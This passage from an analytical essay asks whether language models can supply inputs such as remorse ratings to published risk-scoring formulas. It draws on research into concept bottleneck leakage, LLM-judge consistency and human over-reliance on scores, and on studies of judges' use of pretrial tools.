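Karp would stop scoring attitudes unless someone can show that it works. She argues that attitude items are only weakly related to reoffending and can make a tool's predictions worse, and she would have assessors explain a person's needs in words. This seems right for tools that judges use at sentencing. Dropping question 19 would have left Rodriguez with his official disciplinary record, which was clean for ten years. Wexler points out that records contain judgments too, since guards can single out a prisoner or a racial group for punishment. But a recorded infraction at least refers to something that supposedly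 happened, and a prisoner can try to show that it didn't.

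## What happens when an opaque AI model supplies the inputs?

Having several experts rate the same prisoner takes hours. A large language model, a program trained on text to read and write, can rate the same file several times in minutes. An agency could therefore let a model fill in the form and still publish the formula that adds up the answers.

The designers write a list of questions, such as whether a person shows remorse. The model reads the person's file and answers each question. Software then applies the published formula to the answers, and anyone can check that step by hand. The model's reading of the file remains opaque because of its complexity.

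Researchers have built many systems of this kind for text, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists several in which the language model also proposes the questions. The developers of the four systems described below tested them on loans, exam answers, job applications, online debates and hospital records. None of the tests used criminal cases, so the results apply to courts only by analogy.

### Ten questions about a borrower

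In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the questions as well as answer them. The model proposed ten yes-or-no questions based on some labeled examples and answered them for every training case. A logistic regression then estimated the weights. The researchers gave the model the cases the regression had got wrong and the questions that had contributed nothing, and the model replaced the weak questions. They repeated this for 15 rounds.

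One test was to predict from a credit report whether someone was at risk of defaulting on a home equity loan. The ten questions and the regression were right 69.0% of the time, while the model's own verdict on each report was right only 50.7% of the time. The model classed 81% of the people in the test as at risk, but only half were. The model's own verdicts were more accurate at sorting news stories into four topics, with 89.7% right against 81.3% for the questions and regression.

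The credit comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the formula. The regression was trained on 400 labeled cases, while the direct verdict came from a single prompt with no labeled cases. A regression that only counted the words in each report, trained on the same data, was right 62.3% of the time, so the training data probably accounts for much of the advantage over the direct verdict.

The questions also limit what a court could learn from this test. Two of the most heavily weighted ones asked whether the person was using more than 40% of their revolving credit and whether they had fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts. Both can be calculated from numbers in the credit report. The researchers had sensibly told the model to avoid questions that needed subjective judgment, so the credit result doesn't show whether a model can rate remorse. Butler and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated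 model can corrupt a transparent formula, and they advise checking the model's answers separately from the final predictions.

### Checking the inputs on exam answers

Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) did check the answers in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*. Their system, AnalyticScore, grades American schoolchildren's short written answers to ten science and reading questions. A language model first reads a batch of answers and extracts up to 15 statements that children make in them. For each new answer, a model then rates every statement as fully present, partly present or absent, repeating each rating until one result has come up three times. A regression assigns points to the ratings, and the total determines the grade.

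The researchers measured agreement with the official grades using quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. On this task, AnalyticScore's readable formula scored 0.72. That was below the best opaque system (0.78) and human graders (0.88), but above GPT-4.1 (0.63), which was given sample answers and asked directly for a grade.

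Seven people with teaching experience also rated 150 pairs of answers and statements. In science, the models' ratings agreed closely with the human majority (0.89 to 0.95), but in literature, agreement was only about 0.5 for two of the three models. In nearly every comparison, agreement was lowest for "partly present". These figures are rough because there were only 50 pairs per subject, but rating remorse seems much more like interpreting a story than spotting a scientific fact.

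### Which questions belong on the list?

A published formula lets people contest only the factors it names, so it matters whether the list is complete. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) tested this with 200 invented cover letters for a security job at Google, in which the researchers had planted 16 relevant qualities, such as years of experience.

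A model compared two letters at a time and named the qualities on which they differed. A second model grouped similar phrases together. The researchers then estimated a score for every letter on every quality, assuming that when the model cites a quality, the chance that it prefers the first letter is

σ(Δ + β)

Here Δ is the difference between the two letters' scores on that quality, β is the model's general tendency to choose whichever letter comes first, and σ converts any number into a probability. Estimating β separately keeps order effects out of the scores.

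This method recovered all 16 qualities. GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, recovered 13 when it read all the letters at once and listed the qualities itself. The comparisons cost $3.45 and the single reading cost 26 cents, a trivial difference if the list will affect people's lives.

### A checklist that needs no model

A model can also help write a formula without being involved in its use. AgentScore, a system presented in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), builds medical checklists this way. A language model proposes rules without access to any patient's record. Ordinary software tests each rule on patient data and drops those that predict badly or duplicate another rule. A second model call rejects medically implausible rules, and a third assembles the checklist, in which every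 rule is worth one point.

One of the resulting checklists predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. It uses FEV₁, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the normal amount. A patient gets a point for each of these:

- FEV₁ has fallen at least 15% from its best level in five years.
- FEV₁ is 50% or less.
- FEV₁ is 30% or less.
- The patient has needed intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

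Two points mean high risk. A nurse can work out the score by hand, and a reader can see that anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or less also meets the 50% rule, so that one measurement is enough for a high-risk rating. A reader can also see that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call this a one-year mortality score in their text but a three-year one in the caption, which a hospital would need to resolve before using it.

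Across eight prediction tasks based on hospital records, AgentScore's checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression. When a language model wrote the checklist without testing against data, the average fell to 0.59. The language model was a useful source of ideas, and testing filtered out the bad ones.

This is the safer design wherever the relevant facts are already on record. It doesn't help with remorse, because hospital machines and court clerks don't measure it. But AgentScore nearly matched logistic regression without any subjective ratings, so an agency should have to show that such a rating improves its predictions before adding one.

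### One rating that decides four cases in ten

A hypothetical risk assessment tool gives a person 0 to 5 points for recorded facts such as missed hearings and convictions. A language model then rates whether the person shows remorse, based on their file. A rating of "no remorse" adds 3 points, and a total of 4 or more counts as high risk.

| Points from recorded facts | Total if the model finds remorse | Total if the model finds no remorse | Does the rating decide the category? |
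|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, low | 3, low | No |
| 1 | 1, low | 4, high | Yes |
| 2 | 2, low | 5, high | Yes |
| 3 | 3, low | 6, high | Yes |
| 4 | 4, high | 7, high | No |
| 5 | 5, high | 8, high | No |

If 400 of every 1,000 people have 1 to 3 recorded points, and the model's remorse rating is wrong for 10% of them, then 40 people, or 4% of all cases, end up in the wrong category. Rechecking the sums will not find any of these errors, because the addition is correct even when the rating is wrong.

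The points table also makes the remorse rating look less important than the recorded facts, because remorse accounts for 3 of the 8 possible points. The rating's real influence depends on how many people are close enough to the cut-off for 3 points to change their category, and the table doesn't include that number.

An average error rate can also be misleading. Suppose a vendor tests the rating on all 1,000 people and finds 100 errors. If the people in the middle have the most ambiguous files, they could account for 80 of those errors. The vendor would still advertise a 10% error rate, but 8% of all cases would be in the wrong category instead of 4%.

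Errors are also hard to define because no record shows whether a person truly felt remorse. The best available standard may be the majority view of several careful readers, which Kim and colleagues used to judge their inputs. If those readers often disagree, part of the 10% reflects their disagreement rather than the model's mistakes.

### When a rating carries more than its label

Computer scientists call this two-step design a concept bottleneck model. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, credits its general form to Koh and colleagues in 2020. A typical example identifies birds. One part of the system estimates from a photograph whether the bird has black wings, a medium-sized body and so on, and a second part predicts the species from those estimates. The estimates, called concepts, form the bottleneck because all the information the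 second part gets about the photograph is supposed to pass through them. In a court's version, the file replaces the photograph, the ratings are the concepts, and the published formula is the second part.

A rating can carry information that its label doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of the concepts it rates is the tumor's grade, meaning how aggressive the tumor looks under a microscope. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. During training, the system may learn to encode signs of spread in the number it reports for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

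They define two kinds of leakage using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the system's rating of it and Y the outcome, a rating leaks information about the outcome when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

The rating is more informative about the outcome than the true value would be. A rating can also be more informative about another concept than the true value would be.

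A court might try to avoid this leakage by allowing only yes-or-no ratings, which leave less room for hidden information than a number such as 0.83. Parisini and colleagues regard yes-or-no concepts as free of leakage by definition, provided that the two parts of the system learn separately. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage still occurs with yes-or-no concepts, but is weaker. It is safer to assume some leakage when a language model reads a whole file, because other facts in the file can influence its answer about remorse even if nobody trained it to predict arrests.

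Suppose 1,000 defendants come in equal numbers from two neighborhoods. In both, 30% lack remorse, and remorse has no effect on who gets arrested again. Police make more arrests in the first neighborhood, so 50% of its defendants are arrested again, compared with 30% in the second. The model rates 70% of defendants from the first neighborhood and 30% from the second as having "no remorse", and within each neighborhood the rating is unrelated to who will be arrested again.

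The model now rates 500 people as remorseless, 350 of them from the first neighborhood. Of these 500, 220 (44%) have a new arrest, compared with 180 (36%) of the other 500. The rating predicts arrest even though remorse itself doesn't. A regression would therefore give "no remorse" a positive weight, and a validation study would confirm that the input is useful. The published table would list points for lack of remorse, but people would actually be getting those points because of where they live.

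If a long criminal record makes the model more likely to rate a defendant as remorseless, the record counts twice, once openly and once through the rating, as it may have in *Loomis*.

Good final predictions don't rule any of this out. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested systems that learned their concepts from labels supplied by AI models instead of human experts. One task was to detect a red pill in computer-generated pictures. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labeled the shapes and colors and scored only about 0.3 out of 1 for both precision (the share of its labels that were right) and recall (the share of true features it found). A system trained on CLIP's labels still scored 0.96 out of 1 for its final answers.

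In a second task, identifying the gender of celebrities from photographs, four such systems scored 0.95 or more. Their leakage ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system trained on human labels also leaked, at 0.41, so expert labeling doesn't always prevent leakage. The systems trained on AI labels hardly leaked when they identified birds. These were fairly small image models, and stronger ones would probably label more accurately. But Debole and colleagues point out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the final answers worse, which applies to systems of any size.

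A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicts the answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts. A vendor could truthfully report a near-zero score for a system whose displayed ratings have little effect on its decisions.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been too hostile to leakage. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a system limited to them can become too inaccurate to be useful. With the right training, a system can use some unlisted information and still respond sensibly when a person corrects a concept. This argument is good for identifying birds but poor for sentencing, where the extra accuracy would come from factors that the defendant can't see or dispute. If the list lacks something important, a court should want its designers to add it openly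 or admit that the formula can't account for it.

### Would the model give the same rating again?

When a defendant's category depends on one AI rating, the wording of the question given to the model can affect that rating. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) examines models that rated summaries and chatbot replies, and no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion. In one dataset, reliability was 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. More detailed instructions made the ratings vary less. An agency that publishes "no remorse: 3 points" without the exact instructions therefore omits information that can change the result.

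The order of the material can matter too. When Arnaudo and colleagues had four models choose the better of two student essays, some models strongly favored a particular position. In the most extreme case, β had an absolute value of 2.6, which means that the model would choose the essay in its favored position about 93% of the time if both were equally good. Nobody rates defendants in pairs this way, but a model sensitive to the order of two essays could also be sensitive to whether the police report or the apology letter comes first in a file.

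Repeating a rating can also produce a different answer, because most models choose their words partly at random. Users can often turn this randomness down to zero, but in the tests for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the researchers had to leave it on because of one model's settings. They also requested the models by undated names, which don't identify a fixed version. If an agency did the same, the vendor might replace the model even though the agency's formula hadn't changed.

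In AnalyticScore's science comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini rated statements as fully present about 7.6% of the time, compared with an estimated 14.4% for o4-mini and 15.3% for human raters. Switching from GPT-4.1-mini to o4-mini would nearly double the number of full ratings, even with the same questions and points. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 models that scored essays, attributes 16.7% of the variance to differences in how harshly the models scored. The Attorney General had to approve new weights for PATTERN, and an agency should treat a new model with the same caution because it can move just as many people between categories.

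As with human raters, repeating a rating cancels only the errors that vary from one repeat to the next. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two small models gave highly repeatable ratings that were only weakly related to those of a human panel. A model that treats a flat tone in a transcript as a lack of remorse will be wrong about the same people however often it is run.

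The formula also ignores any uncertainty in the rating. Suppose a model would answer "no remorse" in 51 of 100 runs for one man and in all 100 for another. If the answer used for both is "no remorse", both get 3 points. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for ignoring uncertainty in language models' labels and proposes accounting for it when estimating the formula.

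Ratings of different qualities may also be less separate than they look. A teacher who likes an essay's style may give it extra credit for its argument, which psychologists call a halo effect. As with leakage between concepts, each rating then contains more information about the others than it should. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured how strongly ratings of different qualities were correlated after accounting for real differences between essays. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

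The median model had a smaller halo than either human rater on both sets of essays. On one set its halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans, and on the other it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No model had a larger halo than the worse of the two humans on either set. Replacing human assessors with models might therefore reduce this problem, although results from essays may not hold for case files.

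Some halo effect remains, where one impression colors several ratings, and a formula makes it worse by adding those ratings together. If a model rates remorse, attitude and cooperation, and one bad impression lowers all three, the defendant loses points three times for the same thing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* follows the usual advice of asking about one criterion at a time. A further precaution would be to show the model only the material relevant to each criterion, so that it would rate remorse from the defendant's statements without seeing his record or address.

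### What people gain from named inputs

These problems would be worse if the model only declared someone high-risk. Under a published formula, a man with 2 recorded points and a "no remorse" rating can see that the rating raises his total from 2 to 5. He knows which finding to challenge, can point to the apology in his file, and can show that a correction would change his category, which Loomis couldn't do.

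AnalyticScore lets an examiner who thinks the model overlooked part of a student's answer change the rating of the relevant statement and recalculate the grade. Its explanation shows how a different rating would have changed the grade. A model is also easier to test than a human assessor. Glenn Rodriguez had to find another prisoner whose reassessment differed only in question 19, whereas anyone with access to a model could change one sentence in a file and run it again.

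Corrections are most straightforward when the ratings are yes-or-no answers and the formula is a simple sum. Some newer bottleneck designs represent each concept by a long list of numbers, which makes predictions more accurate but leaves more room for hidden information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that such designs may be less interpretable than the originals, and that leakage of this information makes corrections less effective.

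Named inputs can also help expose bias. Butler and colleagues point out that an accuracy of 50.7% on the credit test could be mistaken for a sign that the task was hard, when in fact the model was calling nearly everyone a bad risk. They credit their readable questions with exposing this, although anyone could have found the same bias by counting the model's verdicts. The questions are more useful for finding the source of a bias. In the neighborhood example, an auditor who compared the ratings would see "no remorse" for 70% of people from one area and 30% from the other. With only an overall verdict, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model was treating the groups differently because of their records, their supposed attitudes or something else.

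### Reasons that come after the rating

A model can also write a paragraph to justify its answer. Kim and colleagues advise against relying on these paragraphs, because research has shown that they often don't reflect how the model reached its answer. In their system, the model reasons in writing before each rating because this improves the ratings. The system then discards the text and shows the student only the ratings and the points.

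Arnaudo and colleagues' essay comparisons give some idea of how informative such reasons are. Each model chose the better of two essays, then named the qualities in which that essay was ahead. The four models largely agreed on which qualities mattered but often disagreed on how much. For example, in one set of essays, the estimated importance of well-controlled sentences ranged from 0.82 to 2.11 across the models.

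The researchers then compared two methods of predicting which qualities a model would cite for a new pair of essays. One used only how often the model cited each quality in general, and the other also used the estimated difference between the two essays. The second method's error was 3% to 23% lower. The stated reasons were therefore related to the essays, but the model's general habits explained much of them. The reasons were also one-sided, because the models were instructed to leave out anything in which the losing essay was better. A court that asked a model to justify a high-risk rating could get a similarly one-sided list.

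In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) make the legal case against explanations written after the fact. They imagine a disability benefits system that awards points for the words in an application and requires 100 points for approval. Being able to walk might lower the score by 50 points, or by only 25 if the file mentions a walker. As software adds exceptions to match past decisions, the score becomes impossible to explain, and officials may be tempted to have a chatbot write a plausible explanation afterward.

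Part of their objection, that language models invent facts and merely predict the next word, has weakened as models have improved. Their other argument doesn't depend on how capable the models are. An explanation written to fit a score played no part in producing it, so an applicant who refutes the explanation hasn't challenged the actual basis of the decision. They also point out that judges sometimes change their minds while writing an opinion, which can't happen if a machine writes the opinion after the result is fixed.

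A justification could still be useful if the model had to quote the passage it based its rating on. The defendant could check whether the passage exists, whether it is about him and whether it supports the rating. The quoted passage might not have caused the rating, but a rating that no passage in the file supports should not stand.

The official uses that Pasquale and Malgieri describe are more modest than a formula with model-rated inputs. The US Social Security Administration speeds up some disability claims with software that simply matches words on the application form against the agency's published list of grave illnesses. In Colombia, a judge used ChatGPT to write part of a ruling about an autistic child's right to health care. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but Pasquale and Malgieri read this rule as covering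 only the scoring system, not a chatbot that explains its scores.

One proposal would allow opaque scoring to speed up approval of the most urgent claims, but never allow automation to deny a plausible one. Anyone the software did not approve would still get an ordinary decision with human reasons. This is an attractive rule for benefits, but the designers of a risk formula could evade it by turning a penalty into a deduction. The invented tool adds 3 points for "no remorse" and has a cut-off of 4. Its designers could instead subtract 3 points for remorse and lower the cut-off to 1. The model would then seem only to help people, but the same people would be rated high-risk. To truly follow the rule, a court would have to set the cut-off using the recorded facts alone and let the model's rating only move people below it.

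## Do people who see a score catch its mistakes?

A wrong rating or a miscounted court date does less harm if the judge notices it before acting on the score. Courts rely on this to some extent; Wisconsin's highest court accepted COMPAS at sentencing partly because judges would weigh the score alongside other evidence. In an early series of large experiments, a published formula made mistakes harder to notice, although it should have helped by showing which facts produced the total.

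### One bedroom, three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price from a linear regression, but the researchers showed only some people the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

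One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

Seeing a short formula helped people guess what the model would predict, but it did not help them decide when to trust the model. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy its prices, but those who saw the formula copied them no more closely than the others did. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without the model came closer to the sale price than people with it.

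The most likely explanation is that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes as well as those who didn't. In a fourth, a message in red warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, and again the weights made no significant difference. Courts could easily adopt both remedies. A judge could note a tentative decision before opening the score, and software could flag a case unlike those used to build the formula.

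The participants were members of the public paid at most $2.50 for a short task, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about judges. The experiments suggest that a published formula helps some readers more than others. The researchers saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment accordingly. Reading the weights this way can reveal a formula's weaknesses to someone looking for them, but a person who uses the formula on one case after another may stop looking closely at the cases.

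### When an AI system explains its answer

Newer studies have tested AI systems that give reasons for their answers and found similar results. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several in which explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Interventions meant to make people think harder reduced this over-reliance but didn't make them better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

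*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that such an explanation can still raise overall accuracy. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person who accepts 70% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right, gets 62 right by keeping 56 of the AI's correct answers and reversing 6 of its mistakes. If an explanation persuades the same person to accept 90%, the total rises to 74, but the person reverses only 2 of the 20 mistakes. A court that measured only accuracy would call this an improvement, though a defendant with a wrong score would be less likely to have it corrected.

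*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found this pattern in its test of a system that combines several kinds of data. It suggests that seeing the system's reasoning gave people no evidence about whether the answer was right.

When the AI in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments had less than half unassisted raters' odds of giving the correct label. When the researchers left out the AI's judgments, raters did not do significantly worse than those without help. Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system that gave explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognize the bias.

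An explanation is more useful if it gives people something to check, and the PSA does this fairly well. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that judges receive the scores along with the nine answers and the entries in the criminal record behind those answers. A judge can therefore check whether a missed hearing appears in the court file, but nothing on the printout helps the judge check whether this person will miss another one.

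### Screeners who could look at the file

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, did better than the apartment guessers. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home or that the family would be reported again. A software fault wrongly set some facts about the families to zero, which made some scores too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

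Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After an investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. If a call's placement score was high enough, they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. They investigated 66% of all the calls flagged this way and 57% of those flagged by mistake, dismissing the other 43% despite the extra step.

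De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human errors. These judges showed the opposite pattern. They tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly light ones for violent offenses. People may be most willing to correct the mistakes that worry them most, which for a child-welfare worker are probably missed cases of abuse.

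The Allegheny workers had advantages in catching the score's mistakes. They could hear the caller and open the county's own records, which still held the correct facts that the software had turned into zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A new employee trained with the score might rely on it more, though nobody has tested this in Allegheny.

The workers saw only the score, not its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, since a worker would have seen a zero beside a family with a long history. They also think workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The apartment experiments make the second possibility plausible, but a false zero is much easier to recognize than a badly chosen weight.

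### Showing the PSA to a judge at random

The Dane County trial tested a published formula in real hearings. In a random half of the hearings, the court received the PSA scores and the recommendation. In the other half, the researchers could calculate the recommendation, but the judge didn't see it. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, and the counts in the 2024 version of their paper show how often the judge and the recommendation agreed.

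| Recommendation and decision | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **Disagreement** | **30.1%** | **24.5%** |

Showing the judge the PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, from about 70% to about 75%. Agreement was presumably high even when the PSA was hidden because the judge's decisions and the PSA's recommendations were based on much the same criminal record. Without the half of cases in which the PSA was hidden, an observer might have concluded from the 75% agreement that the tool was determining the judge's decisions.

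### Nobody sees what a jailed person would have done

It is harder to tell whether the extra agreement improved the decisions. Cash bail was needless if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but nobody can observe that outcome once the judge sets cash bail. The person may have been in jail, and even someone who paid and went home may have behaved differently with money at stake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

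One approach is to assume that people who stayed in jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. But the judge may have kept them there because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police officer's account. In that case, they were riskier than their scores indicated, and the assumption makes the judge look needlessly harsh.

Randomization avoids the assumption when researchers want to know what difference the PSA made. The two halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, because chance alone decided which half a case fell into. Each of these people either got a signature bond, which researchers can count as a successful release, or got needless cash bail, which they can't count. Since the total is the same in both halves, any drop in successful releases must be matched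 by an equal rise in needless cash bail:

change in needless cash bail = successful releases without the PSA − successful releases with the PSA

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half has 1,000 people, with 600 successful releases without the PSA and 580 with it. If 750 people in each half would have stayed out of trouble if released, judges set needless cash bail in 150 cases without the PSA and 170 with it. If the true number is 700, the counts are 100 and 120. Nobody knows which total is right, but in both cases the PSA added 20 needless decisions. Releases followed by a new arrest can be counted directly. If there were 180 of those without the PSA and 165 with it, the PSA prevented 15 mistaken releases and caused 20 needless cash bail decisions.

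In the real data, showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of mistake, overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. The judge's decisions moved toward the recommendations without becoming more accurate. The judge also didn't get significantly better at choosing which recommendations of cash bail to reject.

### Would the formula have done better alone?

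No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so comparing the PSA with judges requires a different method. Only cases where the judge and the PSA disagreed affect the comparison, because in all other cases both made the same decision. In the half of the trial where the judge didn't see the PSA, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and Ben-Michael and colleagues could see how they behaved. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the PSA recommended release, and no one knows how they would have behaved if released under the PSA's recommendation. The researchers calculated the best and worst results those unknown outcomes allowed, which gives a range instead of a single number.

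A rough version of the calculation shows why even a range can be informative. In the worst case for the judge, all 89 of those cash bail decisions were needless. Following the PSA would still have led to more needless cash bail if at least 90 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. This seems very likely, even if the 195 were somewhat riskier than average, because about a quarter of people in the data had a new arrest.

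The full analysis led to the same conclusion. The PSA alone would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in how often they released someone who had a new arrest. The judge's decisions were clearly better overall if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. At lower ratios, neither was clearly better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tested, from 0.01 to 100.

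Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Its choices would also have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's in every group they examined, without clearly reducing the other kind of mistake. Llama 3 is an old model, and it wasn't given the police accounts that the judge read. The result is a reason not to assume that a language model will be more lenient or more accurate than a points table, but it doesn't show how a current model with the whole file would do.

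### The final results

These figures come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that one judge handled all the cases in the original study, so the findings on accuracy may reflect that judge's habits. The judge saw the PSA in about every other case and could have learned to estimate the score in the rest, which would have made the measured effect too small. The researchers looked only at first arrests to limit this carry-over, and earlier checks had found no sign of it.

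The final results were much the same. Danser and colleagues report that the commissioners, the judicial officers who hold these hearings, moved modestly toward the recommendations. The effect is clear among people with a new-arrest score of 5, like the 22-year-old shoplifting defendant. The share who got a signature bond fell from 58% when the PSA was hidden to 45% when it was shown. Most of that difference was made up by more people getting cash bail of $500 or less.

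Yet 28% of people in the PSA group had a new arrest, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did not separate risky from safe people well in Dane County, where people with quite different failure-to-appear scores missed court at similar rates. The type of bail also seems to have had little effect on behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, while the other 95% would behave the same way on either. If that is right, even perfect predictions could not have prevented many arrests through bail decisions, though they could still have spared people from paying bail or waiting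 in jail for no benefit.

### Most judges in one city overrode badly

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reaches a much less favorable conclusion about judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to use a pretrial risk tool. The tool recommends release or detention, and judges often override it for defendants with both high and low scores.

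Simply counting new arrests would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so see more of them arrested. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of those released miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 800 defendants with the lowest scores. If 144 of them would miss court or be arrested again, the judge's choices led to 16 more such cases than the algorithm's would have.

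Outcomes are missing here too, because the judge jailed some of the 800 people whom the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimated how those people would have behaved by comparing judges. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. Suppose that, among low-scoring defendants, 14% get into trouble when a judge releases 80% of them, and 15% when another judge releases 90%. Extending the line suggests about 16% would if a judge released them all. The researchers repeated this for many cut-offs to match every judge's release rate. The method depends on extending the line correctly, but several ways of doing so gave similar results.

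On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin toss. Angelova and colleagues found that the remaining 10% beat the algorithm and also made fairer decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study included only 62 judges, so the 10% amounts to about six people.

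The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates for defendants with similar scores and records, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

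In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were more likely to order treatment or counseling and less likely to set money bail. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups looked similar in age, politics and experience, so a court could not easily have identified the better judges in advance.

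The better judges had information about health and money that would not appear in a published points table. Requiring every judge to follow the formula would prevent many bad overrides in this city, but it would also stop the few judges who improve on the formula from overriding it.

### Virginia's judges used the tool less over time

In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing tool intended to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarized by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that a person's age, marital status and employment predicted lighter sentences than the tool advised. Race also predicted departures from the tool's advice, with black defendants getting longer sentences.

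A judge could defend some of this, since a steady job may be a good reason to keep someone in the community, but the racial pattern is much harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it may come from bias against people outside the judge's own group, though we can't tell from the pattern alone what any judge was thinking. Researchers could at least see the pattern, because they had a published recommendation to compare each sentence with.

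Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if every judge had followed the tool. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison, sentences were shorter, and reoffending rose slightly. They assumed that imprisoned people were no riskier than released people with the same score, so the true increase in reoffending could be larger.

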